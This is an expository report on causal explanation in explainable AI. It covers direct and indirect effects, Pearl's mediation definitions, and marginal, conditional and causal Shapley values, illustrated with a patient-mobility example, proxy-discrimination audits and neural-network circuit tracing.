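# Causal explanations of a model's predictions: direct causes, indirect causes and the direction of each effect

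## What a causal answer to "why this prediction?" has to state

Machine-learning models predict outcomes such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or how well a patient will recover, often through calculations too large for anyone to follow. The field of explainable AI tries to give reasons for these predictions. It most often produces a score for each *feature* (an input variable of the model) that measures how much the feature mattered to the *output* (the trained model's prediction). A causal explanation also states which features affect the output directly, which affect it by changing something else first, and whether each feature raises or lowers the output.

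Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models*, illustrate the difference with an invented patient called Hans. His record gives his age as 93.8, nutrition as 58.8, health as 2.6 and mobility as 26.2. The patients' average mobility is 35.6, so a doctor might ask why Hans's is so low. The example includes a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In this graph, greater age improves nutrition but lowers health, better nutrition improves health, and better health improves mobility.

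With the graph in hand the answer is short. Hans moves badly because his health is bad, his health is bad mostly because he is old, and his good nutrition works in the other direction. (Fixed rules can produce such a sentence from the graph.)

Zečević and colleagues then tried CXPlain, an existing method that scores each feature by how much a model's prediction error grows without it. Age scored highest, followed by nutrition and then health. Health is the only direct cause of mobility, but nothing in the list marked it as direct. Age and nutrition both scored high, although age harms Hans's mobility and nutrition helps it. For a similar patient, nutrition scored above age, and for another, both lost their importance.

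This is one synthetic example from researchers with a rival method, so it is weak evidence about how CXPlain performs elsewhere. But a ranking by size always leaves out the sign of each effect and the route it takes, however accurate the sizes are. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (Dhami and Kersting, 2025) reports a similar limit in LEWIS, a method that scores features by counterfactuals (what would have happened had a feature been different). On a later version of the Hans data, LEWIS's scores did not separate direct from indirect effects, and only trial and error showed whether a given value of a feature helped or hurt.

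### Causal models and the effects in them

A *structural causal model* turns a graph like Hans's into equations. In the framework of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, it consists of named variables **V**, unobserved influences **U** (the noise), one equation for each named variable, and a probability distribution over the noise. Each equation gives a variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise term. Writing A, N, H and M for age, nutrition, health and mobility, and assuming that every relation is linear, Hans's model is

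$$A = U_A,\qquad N = \alpha A + U_N,\qquad H = \beta A + \gamma N + U_H,\qquad M = \delta H + U_M$$

α, γ and δ are positive and β is negative. Zečević and colleagues also assume that β is larger in size than γ, which is why "mostly" appears with age in the answer. The equations run only from the causes on the right to the effect on the left, so in this model, physiotherapy that improved Hans's mobility would not improve his health.

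An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside. It replaces the equation for X with the constant x, which deletes every arrow into X and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This differs from observing that X = x. In these data, age raises nutrition, so a doctor who selects well-nourished patients will tend to select old ones and may find that their health is worse than average. Putting a patient on a good diet improves their health without changing their age.

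The *total effect* of changing X from a reference value x\* to a new value x is the resulting change in the average of Y, with everything downstream free to respond:

$$\mathrm{TE} = E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

where $Y_x$ stands for the value that Y would take under do(X = x). Part of this change may pass through a *mediator*, a variable Z that lies on a path from X to Y, as health lies between age and mobility. The *direct effect* is the part that passes through no mediator, and the *indirect effect* is the part that passes through at least one.

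Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, gives two ways of making the direct effect precise. The *controlled* direct effect holds the mediator at one chosen value z for everybody. The *natural* direct effect holds it, for each individual, at the value it would have had under x\*:

$$\mathrm{CDE}_z = E[Y_{x,z}] - E[Y_{x^*,z}]\qquad\qquad \mathrm{NDE} = E[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

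The indirect effect is harder to isolate, because no choice of a value for Z will switch off the arrow that runs straight from X to Y. Pearl's solution is to leave X at its reference value and give the mediator the value it would have had if X had changed:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = E[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

The total effect of a change need not equal the sum of its natural direct and indirect effects. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and for whom the treatment works only in the presence of aspirin. Suppose recovery counts as 1, no recovery counts as 0, and aspirin alone does nothing. The total effect of the treatment is 1, because the treated patient recovers. The controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at "yes" is also 1. The natural direct effect is 0, because the untreated patient takes no aspirin and the treatment does nothing without it. The indirect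 effect is also 0, because aspirin does nothing without the treatment. Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from x back to x\*. For this patient the reverse indirect effect is −1, so the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1.

Linear models are free of this complication, since reversing a change there simply reverses the sign of its effect. Direct and indirect effects then add up to the total. There is also a simple rule for computing them, which Pearl (2017), in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, traces to the path analysis that the geneticist Sewall Wright began in 1921. The effect along one path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows, and the total effect is the sum of these products over all directed paths from cause to effect. For a one-unit increase in each of Hans's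 variables this gives:

| Cause | Direct effect on mobility | Indirect effect on mobility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 0 | βδ + αγδ |
| Nutrition | 0 | γδ |
| Health | δ | 0 |

Age affects mobility through two paths. The effect through health alone is negative (βδ), and the effect through nutrition and then health is positive (αγδ), so the sign of the total effect depends on the values of the coefficients.

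"Holding the mediator constant" in these definitions means intervening to fix its value. Analysts have often taken it to mean comparing people who happen to have the same value of the mediator, which Pearl calls the mediation fallacy. Suppose that age on the whole lowers health but has no direct effect on mobility, and that an unrecorded injury lowers both health and mobility. If an old and a young patient have equally poor health, the young one is more likely to have the injury, because age already accounts for some of the old patient's poor health. The young patient will therefore move worse on average, and a regression that controls for health would wrongly show age directly improving mobility.

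### Attribution scores, baselines and Shapley values

Most explanation methods in use compute something else. An *attribution score* is a feature's share in one particular prediction. In the additive kind, as *The Explanation Game* (2019) defines it, the scores account exactly for the distance between the output f(x) and a *baseline* φ₀:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_n$$

The baseline is usually the model's average output. It can also be the output for a neutral input, such as an empty text for a model that classifies the mood of texts.

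Many sets of scores would satisfy this equation, so a method needs a principle for dividing up the distance. The most popular one comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share a group's winnings among members whose contributions depend on who else is taking part. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee built their method SHAP on it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), and according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) their software is the most famous package for the purpose. The idea is to let the features become known one after another, note how far each one moves the expected output, and average over all possible orders. For a set N of n features, the *Shapley value* of feature i is

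$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known.

An invented model that predicts mobility has two features, age and health, but its formula uses only health. Its average output is 35.6 and its output for a patient named Hans is 27.6, which leaves a difference of −8.0 points to divide between the two features. The average output for patients of Hans's age is 31.6, because most of them are in poor health. Once Hans's health is known, the output is 27.6 whether or not his age is known.

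| Order in which the features become known | Age adds | Health adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age, then health | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Health, then age | 0 | −8.0 |
| Average of the two (Shapley value) | −2.0 | −6.0 |

Age receives a score of −2.0 even though the model does not use it. The score comes entirely from the link between age and health among the patients. If v is instead defined so that learning a patient's age leaves the distribution of health unchanged, age has no effect, and the scores are 0 for age and −8.0 for health. Both pairs are proper Shapley values. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) makes this point in general. The main argument for the Shapley value is a theorem that it is the only division with certain good properties, but the theorem applies only once v is chosen, and different choices give very different scores.

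An attribution score is also not a causal effect by default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, notes that most of them compute associations relative to some reference distribution. The scores become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Users rarely state these assumptions, and they hold even more rarely. In the example, the −2.0 might be part of a real effect of age that passes through health, but it would be the same if age and health merely had a common cause.

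### The contrast in a why-question

The baseline also provides a point of comparison, because nobody can explain why Hans's mobility is 26.2 without some idea of what else it might have been. Zečević and colleagues define a *why-question* as a comparison between an individual's value and the population average, and the question is valid only if the comparison is true. "Why is Hans's mobility bad?" is valid because 26.2 is below the average of 35.6, while "Why is Hans's mobility good?" is invalid and gets no answer. Dhami and Kersting later allowed other statistics in place of the average, such as the tenth percentile.

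Philosophers call the event that happened the *fact* and the alternative that did not happen the *foil*. Tim Miller's survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), shows that whether an answer is good can depend on the foil. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the alternative was to leave it closed, but a bad one if the alternative was to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot explains that equally well. Some philosophers deny that every why-question has an implicit foil, and hold that a plain question about a fact asks for the whole chain of causes. Even so, a contrast makes the question easier to answer, because the answer can leave out whatever the fact and the foil have in common.

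The same is true of attribution scores. Suppose the doctor wants to know why the predicted mobility is low *for a man of Hans's age*. The baseline is now 31.6, which leaves a difference of only −4.0 points to explain. All of that difference is attributed to health and none to age, although neither the model nor the patient has changed.

A contrast can also be between two real cases. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes questions with "rather than" (why is Hans's mobility bad rather than average?) from questions with "but" (why is Hans's mobility bad but his neighbour's good?). A proper answer to either gives the difference between the two sides. Two complete explanations would leave the questioner to find that difference.

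### Output and outcome

In the original Hans example, mobility is a measurement from a patient's record. The invented model above returns a *prediction* of mobility, which for Hans is 1.4 points too high. This report calls the real quantity the *outcome* and what the model returns the *output*. The two have different causes, so the question "why?" may have at least two different meanings.

"Why this prediction?" can mean why the model returned this output, or what in the world led to that output. A trained model is itself a causal system, and an unusually easy one to study, because anyone with access can change an input and see what happens. Suppose a clerk changes the age on Hans's form to 60 and leaves the rest as it is. The model that uses only health will return 27.6 again. But if Hans really were 60, he would probably be healthier, his form would show a higher number for health, and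 the output would rise. His age is therefore one of the reasons the output is low, even though the model doesn't use age in its computation.

Basu (2020), in *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability*, expresses the distinction as two questions about a model that predicts lung cancer. The answer to "Why did my model predict a person has cancer?" consists of the features that act on the model directly. The answer to "What caused my model to predict a person has cancer?" also includes the causes of those features. If a gene makes people more likely to smoke, and the model uses smoking but not the gene, the gene belongs only in the second answer.

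Both of these concern the model's output, which can have different causes from the outcome it predicts. In Basu's example, lung cancer causes chest pain, so a model may reasonably use chest pain as a sign of the disease. Chest pain then causes a high output without causing cancer, and a painkiller could lower the predicted risk without treating the tumour. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists this among the field's standard errors: an account can be right about what drives the model and still mislead a reader who takes it for an account of the disease.

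*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) provides evidence that attribution scores depend on the model as well as on the world. In 93,510 pairwise comparisons of models on 24 datasets, models that predicted equally well could still give different attributions, mainly because they belonged to different families of functions. The paper also proves that more data will not close this gap when features interact in producing the outcome.

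Some researchers therefore explain the outcome itself rather than a model's prediction of it. *FADO* (2026) trains a neural network to estimate, from a table of data, how intervening on each feature would change the outcome on average. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, formally treat the question "Why did this outcome occur?" Karimi (2026), in *Position*, suggests first asking what a question in ordinary language is about. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world, so answering it requires a causal model of the world. Answering a question about a network's internal workings requires a causal model of the network. "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about a single decision, and a good answer depends on what would happen to both the applicant's circumstances and the model's output.

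Researchers have taken four main views of what the answer should contain. On the first, a feature gets credit only for its part in the model's own computation, so age gets none if the model uses health alone. The second also counts a feature's effects through other features, and its finer versions divide the credit among the paths or arrows of the causal graph. On the third, an explanation is a sentence built by rule from a causal graph. It separates direct causes from indirect ones and gives a direction for each effect. *Causal Articulation Theory (CAT)* (Zečević, Dhami and Kersting, 2026) develops this view furthest. The fourth, based on a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, explains a single case by identifying a fact that was an actual cause of what happened.

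## Explaining only the model's own computation

The clerk ran an experiment on the model by changing the age on Hans's form and leaving the other entries alone. According to the first of the four views, an explanation needs only experiments of this kind. On this view, the trained model is the whole causal system, with its inputs as the causes and its output as the effect, and the relationship between age and health among real patients is a separate subject.

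This view has many advantages. Its experiments are easy to run and don't require a causal graph of the world, which is rarely available. They can also determine whether a model uses a particular feature or only something correlated with it.

This last point can matter in law. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) describes a moving company that uses a model to decide whom to hire. The model's inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are strongly correlated. If the model selects on lifting ability, the company may be able to plead business necessity. It could not use that defence in the same way if the model selected on gender. An analyst cannot distinguish the two cases from hiring figures alone, because both models would favour men. The analyst therefore replaces the gender on every woman's form with a random value,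 and finds that the model still approves 20% of the women. Doing the same with lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20%. The analyst concludes that lifting ability has more influence than gender on whether this model approves women.

In general, the influence of input i on some quantity Q, such as the approval rate among women, is

$$\iota(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i)$$

where X stands for the real forms and $X_{-i}U_i$ for the same forms with entry i redrawn at random from the population. The redrawing breaks every correlation between that entry and the rest of the form.

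### Why one input cannot act through another

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) puts this idea into Pearl's terms. It distinguishes Hans's real age from the number in the age field, although the two usually have the same value. His real age may affect his real health, but the number in the age field affects only the output, because typing a different number there does not change the number in the health field. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) relies on the same distinction in studying data privacy, and describes a program's inputs as causally isolated from one another.

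Write $\tilde X_i$ for a real feature, $X_i$ for the matching input and $\hat Y = f(X_1,\dots,X_n)$ for the output. The causal graph has an arrow from each $\tilde X_i$ to its $X_i$ and from each $X_i$ to $\hat Y$. The real features may influence one another in any way, but no arrow joins two inputs. Setting a group of inputs T to the values $x_T$ cuts the arrows into those inputs. The remaining inputs, $X_{\bar T}$, still get their values from real people, so they keep their usual joint distribution:

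$$E[\hat Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})]$$

The right-hand side is a *marginal* expectation. It differs from the *conditional* expectation, $E[f(x_T, X_{\bar T}) \mid X_T = x_T]$, which averages only over people who have the values $x_T$. The two are equal if the features are independent. They are also equal if T contains every input, as *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) points out, because then there are no other inputs to infer.

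It follows that no input can have an indirect effect through another input. Let Z stand for all the inputs except $X_i$. An indirect effect would require Z to respond when $X_i$ changes from x\* to x. Since no arrow leads from $X_i$ to Z, its value is the same in both cases, and Pearl's formula gives

$$\mathrm{NIE} = E[\hat Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - E[\hat Y_{x^*}] = E[f(x^*, Z)] - E[f(x^*, Z)] = 0$$

The total effect then equals the natural direct effect, $E[f(x,Z)] - E[f(x^*,Z)]$. This follows from where the system's boundary lies, so no data could refute it. If the software computed a body-mass index from the height and weight fields before passing all three to the model, there would be an arrow from height to body-mass index, and height would have an indirect effect through it.

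### Partial dependence and marginal Shapley values

The simplest use of the marginal expectation is to vary one input and plot the average output. This is a feature's *partial dependence*:

$$\mathrm{PD}_i(x_i) = E[f(x_i, X_{-i})]$$

where $X_{-i}$ stands for all the other inputs. By the equation above, each point on the curve is the average output under do(Xᵢ = xᵢ). A *marginal Shapley value* applies the same rule to every group of features. It is the Shapley value with v(S) defined as $E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$.

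Suppose a model computes predicted mobility as 30 + 0.4 × health − 0.1 × age. The average patient is 60 years old and has a health score of 25, so the average output is 34. For a patient aged 90 with a health score of 5, the output is 23, which is 11 points below the average. Setting age to 90 for everybody lowers the average output to 31, and setting only health to 5 lowers it to 26. The marginal Shapley values are therefore −3 for age and −8 for health. Better health raises the output, but the value for health is negative because this patient's health is below average. In any linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average.

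The two tools give different results when features interact. Datta and colleagues consider a model that returns 1 only for people who are both old and on a high income. Suppose half the population is old, half has a high income, and the two are independent, so the average output is 0.25. For someone who is both, fixing age alone raises the average to 0.5, and so does fixing income alone. Together, these two increases account for only 0.5 of the 0.75 difference between this person's output and the average. The Shapley value divides the remaining 0.25 equally, giving each feature a total of 0.375.

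For a young person on a low income, redrawing either feature alone never changes the output, although redrawing both might. Such cases are common in practice. Datta and colleagues studied a model that predicted income from US census data and found that, for more than half of 19,537 people, no single input had any influence. They therefore redrew groups of inputs together and combined the results into Shapley values. One person, "Mr. X", had capital gains of about $14,000, yet the model classed him as having a low income. He might have suspected his ethnicity or country of origin, but according to the Shapley values, the main influences were his marital status, family relationship and education.

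The choice between marginal and conditional expectations was controversial because of SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined its scores with conditional expectations, then approximated them with marginal ones, which are much easier to compute. Other researchers tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectations were already the right quantity, because conditional expectations can give credit to an input that the model does not use, as in the earlier example where age scored −2.0.

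They also compared the two methods on linear models, including models fitted to smartphone movement data. The marginal scores came closer to the truth, which was defined as the coefficient multiplied by the distance from the average. The marginal score is designed to return that value, so the experiment can show how far apart the methods can be, but not which question to ask.

Marginal expectations also have a drawback. They break the correlations between inputs, which creates people who do not exist, such as a 95-year-old in perfect health. *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) describes three classifiers that use age and income differently but make nearly identical predictions for real people, so they can be distinguished only on artificial cases. But training does little to constrain a model's output on such cases, and the paper proves that if they lie far enough outside the data, fitting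 the data does not constrain the features' influence. A marginal score still describes the model, but it may largely reflect the model's behavior on inputs it will never receive.

### When a cause of the output is also a cause of the outcome

An experiment on a model can sometimes also reveal something about the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study features that are either present (1) or absent (0). They switch one feature on and off in the model, keep everything else on each person's record as it is, and average the change in the output. This is the total effect derived above. They prove that a feature with a non-zero average effect is a direct cause of the *outcome* under four conditions:

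- The data come from a causal graph without loops, and the only independences in the data are those that the graph implies.
- The model reproduces exactly the probability of the outcome given the features.
- No relevant variable is missing.
- No feature is an effect of the outcome.

Once the direct causes are known, the other permitted features add no information about the outcome. In the original Hans example, health is the only direct cause of mobility, so age and nutrition don't improve a perfect model's predictions once it includes a patient's health. Both do affect mobility, but only indirectly, so they correctly score zero as direct causes.

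The fourth condition excludes Basu's chest pain, which helps a model predict lung cancer because the cancer causes it. Failures of the third condition are harder to detect. If a direct cause is missing from the data, a feature that it affects can stand in for it, as ice cream sales might stand in for hot weather in a model that predicts drownings. Cheng and colleagues accept both such a stand-in and any recorded feature that directly causes the missing variable as useful findings. They show that some features can have a non-zero effect without being any of these. They advise against interpreting the scores causally if a missing direct cause has no recorded cause or effect.

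The theorem also states the converse, that every direct cause has a non-zero average effect, but this is true only under a further condition. Suppose a treatment raises the chance of recovery from 50% to 70% for men and lowers it from 50% to 30% for women. Half the patients are men, and men receive the treatment more often. All four conditions can hold, yet the average effect is zero because the two changes cancel out. Looking at the effects for individual patients would reveal the cancellation.

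In simulations with no missing variables, Cheng and colleagues report a match of close to 100% between the true direct causes and the features with non-zero effects. The match was about 84% to 99% with some variables hidden, and fell to 69% to 86% when the hidden variables were direct causes with no recorded stand-in. In a simulated insurance dataset, a logistic regression and a random forest both predicted the cost of a claim with 98.6% accuracy. The logistic regression's six highest-ranked features all described direct causes of the cost, but the random forest's fourth-ranked feature was a severe accident, which is not a direct cause. A specialist who knew the real causes could use this difference to choose between two equally accurate models.

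### Indirect routes inside the model

In a neural network, inputs act on the output through hidden units, the intermediate values that the network computes, though inputs cannot act through one another. Hidden units are mediators in Pearl's sense. Suppose raising an input by 1 raises two hidden units by 1 each, and the output is twice the first unit minus three times the second. The total effect is −1. If the second unit is held fixed while the input is raised, the output rises by 2, which is the effect of the path through the first unit. If the first unit is held fixed instead, the output falls by 3.

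Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues apply this to image classifiers in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*. They choose an output, such as the score for the digit 3. For each unit in the last hidden layer, they cut its outgoing connections and test whether the score changes significantly over many images. If the score falls, the unit is *critical* to that output, and if it rises, the unit is *harmful*. They then move back one layer at a time towards the input, cutting only the connections that lead to critical units. The result is a graph of the routes that support the chosen output.

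The graphs stayed stable when the researchers weakened the connections by varying amounts instead of cutting them. Across 1,000 repetitions, 98% to 100% of the units appeared every time. In four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, disabling fewer than 20% of a class's critical units sharply reduced accuracy on that class. Disabling even half of them affected at most 3.8% of a network's units on average. However, when the researchers used the graphs to find the most important parts of a photograph, the results for these networks were about as faithful as those of existing attribution methods. Ahmad and colleagues intend the graphs for engineers and say the graphs do not supply concepts a layperson could interpret.

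Finding such concepts is one aim of the *attribution graphs* that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, produced for language models at the AI company Anthropic. A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, made of units of which only a few are active at a time. Many of these units respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a topic. (The paper calls them "features", although they are internal to the model.) For one particular text, the method then holds certain parts of the calculation fixed, so that every remaining direct influence between units is linear. The arrow from unit s to unit t gets the weight

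$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active s is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The weights have signs, and the arrows into a unit add up to its total input. A single arrow is a direct effect, and a chain of arrows is an indirect one.

In one example, an 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", giving it a probability of 65%. The graph has two main routes. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of basketball, football and other sports alike. The other starts at the name and leads to units related to basketball, which have positive arrows to "basketball" and negative ones to "football".

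A graph of this kind is a hypothesis, so the researchers tested it by changing units in the original model. Suppressing either the units for "sport" or those for Michael Jordan had a large effect on the answer but a smaller one on the other group, as expected if the two groups affect the answer by parallel routes. In another test, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Suppressing the units for a final digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. Suppressing the units for a final digit of 9 should then have given 92, as if both ended in 6, but the answer was 91. Ameisen and colleagues describe such tests as generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

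The graphs are also incomplete. On texts that the original 18-layer model predicted correctly but without much confidence, the version with substitute units had the same most likely next word only 50% of the time. For each individual text, the researchers add correction terms that make the two versions match exactly. But the graph does not explain these corrections, and an exact match does not prove that both versions reach the answer in the same way. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the least important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the units and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%, but the result can still have tens of thousands of arrows.

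The method's largest omission is an explanation of attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information from one word to another. The method holds the pattern of attention fixed, so a graph can show what information moved but not why the model moved it. The tests also hold the pattern fixed, so they cannot reveal mistakes on this point. In July 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, described a way to explain attention patterns and add them to the graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, which released software in May 2025 for making the graphs on openly available models, described them as only partially revealing a model's steps.

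### Root causes and proxies

The main objection to this view is that it leaves out causes people care about. In the linear example above, the explanation credits −3 of the −11 points to age and −8 to health. Suppose each year of age really lowers a patient's health score by half a point. Being 30 years older than average then accounts for 15 points of this patient's 20-point shortfall in health, and so for 6 of the 8 points credited to health. A doctor looking for the root cause would want to know that age accounts for 9 of the 11 points, 3 directly and 6 through health.

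The same gap can conceal discrimination. Datta and colleagues trained income models with and without gender as an input. These are their results for logistic regression:

| | Gender is an input | Gender is not an input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between gender and output | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| Disparity between men and women | 0.286 | 0.295 |
| Influence of gender on the output | 0.036 | 0 |

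Removing gender from the inputs reduced its influence to zero but left the disparity almost unchanged, because other inputs carried much the same information. An auditor who looked only at the last row would miss the disparity.

Defenders of the view can reply that the zero is correct because the second model does not use gender. The remaining disparity comes from how gender is related to the other features among real people, which is a question about the world. An auditor who accepts this view can still examine the proxies directly. When Datta and colleagues measured each input's influence on the disparity instead of on individual predictions, marital status had more influence than gender.

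A proxy can also be an intermediate result that the model computes. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) looks for intermediate results that are associated with a protected attribute and influence the output. It measures the influence by replacing the result with the one computed for another person chosen at random and counting how often the output changes. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) adapts the test to numerical predictions by using the squared change in the output.

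König, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021) separate the two questions most systematically, in *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)*. In their example, a model uses postcode and job experience but not ethnicity, which is associated with postcode. *Direct importance* is how much replacing one input with noise worsens the model's predictions, so it is zero for ethnicity. The *associative importance* of ethnicity is how much of the model's performance one can recover by replacing every input with noise and then reconstructing the inputs from ethnicity alone. It is above zero if ethnicity helps to predict the outcome through postcode.

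Even together, the two numbers do not show where the information enters, so DEDACT divides each of them. To find how much of ethnicity's associative importance arrives *via* postcode, it reconstructs only postcode from ethnicity and leaves the other inputs as noise. If L is the prediction error, the answer is

$$\mathrm{AI}(\text{ethnicity}\to\text{postcode}) = E[L(\text{all inputs noise})] - E[L(\text{postcode rebuilt from ethnicity, the rest noise})]$$

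In the other direction, it calculates how much of postcode's direct importance comes from ethnicity. It does this by reconstructing postcode from ethnicity while keeping the other inputs at their real values.

König and colleagues tried this on a simulated diagnosis of prostate cancer. PSA, a substance measured in the blood, had wrongly influenced the diagnoses in the training data, so the model received only another biomarker and whether the patient cycled. Using DEDACT, they found that information about PSA still entered through cycling and that all of cycling's importance came from PSA, which suggested removing cycling from the model. This test and a second one, on income, used only linear relations with well-behaved noise, where reconstructing one variable from another is easy. The researchers leave open how well the method works on more complicated data.

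DEDACT's scores measure prediction error, so they do not show whether a feature raises or lowers the model's output. Because DEDACT works without a causal graph, its scores also do not show which way causation runs. In König and colleagues' example, the model gets information about PSA from whether a man cycles, and they cite research suggesting that cycling raises PSA. If it does, lowering a man's PSA would not change whether he cycles, so the model's output would stay the same. A feature can therefore be associated with the output through an input without having an indirect effect on it, and telling the two apart requires knowing which features cause which. Causal Shapley values use that knowledge to give age credit for its effect through health.

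## Counting effects that pass through other features

The second view starts from the 90-year-old patient's real age instead of the number in the age field, so age also gets credit for its effect through health. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) developed this view for Shapley values in *Causal Shapley Values*. They accept that separating real features from a model's inputs, as Janzing and colleagues do, leads to marginal scores. But they don't separate them, because doing so gives no credit to root causes such as genetic markers, whose effects are mostly indirect.

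### The direct and indirect parts of a score

A *causal Shapley value* is a Shapley value with the value function

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

S is the group of features set to the patient's values. The expectation averages over the values the other features would take after that intervention. A *conditional Shapley value* instead uses the conditional expectation, $E[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S]$.

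*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of score for a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. When education changes, marginal scores leave seniority unchanged, although education helps people to gain seniority. Conditional scores let both seniority and age change, although education does not affect age. Scores based on an intervention on education let seniority change but keep age fixed.

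To split a causal score, take one order in which the features become known. Let S be the features before feature i, and R the features after it. The contribution of feature i is

$$\begin{aligned}\phi_i &= v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\\ &= E[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S,x_i)] - E[f(x_S,X_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S)]\end{aligned}$$

Two things differ between these terms. In the first, the model receives the patient's value $x_i$, and the later features have responded to it. Heskes and colleagues separate the two changes by adding and subtracting a term in which the model receives $x_i$ but the later features have not responded:

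$$\begin{aligned}\phi_i =\;& E[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S)] - E[f(x_S,X_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S)] && \text{(direct)}\\ &+ E[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S,x_i)] - E[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S)] && \text{(indirect)}\end{aligned}$$

Averaging each line over all orders gives the direct and indirect parts of the final score.

The model for the 90-year-old was 30 + 0.4 × health − 0.1 × age, and each year of age lowered health by half a point. Suppose age comes first. Entering 90 for everybody lowers the average output from 34 to 31, a direct contribution of −3. Letting health respond lowers average health from 25 to 10 and the output to 25, an indirect contribution of −6. Setting health to the patient's value of 5 removes the last 2 points. If health comes first, it contributes −8. Age then contributes only its direct −3, because health can no longer respond. The averages are:

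| | Direct | Indirect | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Health | −5 | 0 | −5 |

The total effect of age is −9, but its score is −6 because in half of the orders health is already fixed and blocks the indirect effect. Setting health to 5 in the model lowers the average output by 8, but the direct part of health's score is −5 because, in the order that starts with age, health gets credit only for being worse than is usual at age 90.

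A score of this kind averages a feature's effects over situations where different sets of other features are already fixed, so it can differ from the total effect of intervening on the feature. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes too strong a claim when it says that the score "strictly isolates the total causal effect". In a small numerical chain in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), setting the first variable alone raises the expected result from 0.5 to 1, but the variable's causal score is only 0.25 because the mediator is credited with the other half of the 0.5 increase.

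### Four graphs with the same data

Heskes and colleagues use a simple model to show how the scores depend on the causal graph. The model has two features but ignores the first, so its output is f = βx₂. Both features average 0, and the average of x₂ among people with a given x₁ is αx₁. With β = 2, α = 0.5, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the output is 6 and the baseline is 0, so there are 6 points to divide between the two features.

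At least four causal structures could produce this association between the features:

- **Chain:** x₁ affects x₂. In a model of bike rentals, x₁ could be the season and x₂ the temperature.
- **Fork:** x₂ affects x₁. In a model of hotel occupancy, x₂ could be the season and x₁ the temperature.
- **Confounder:** a third variable affects both. A genetic predisposition might cause both obesity (x₁) and sleep apnoea (x₂) in a model that predicts hours of sleep.
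- **Cycle:** obesity and sleep apnoea each make the other worse.

Heskes and colleagues construct the four causal models so that the two features have the same joint distribution in each. We therefore cannot tell from data on the features alone which model is right.

The output depends only on x₂, so it is 6 under every method whenever x₂ is known. The methods differ only in v({1}), the expected output when x₁ alone is known, and in the orders they average over. If x₂ stays at its average of 0, then v({1}) = 0 and the scores are (0, 6). If x₂ moves to αx₁ = 1, then v({1}) = 2, so x₁ adds 2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. Averaging over both orders gives scores of (1, 5).

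Marginal expectations always keep x₂ at its average and conditional expectations always shift it, so neither kind of score depends on the graph. In the fork, conditional scores are therefore calculated as if a warm day could change the season. Causal expectations shift x₂ only in the chain and the cycle, where changing x₁ changes x₂.

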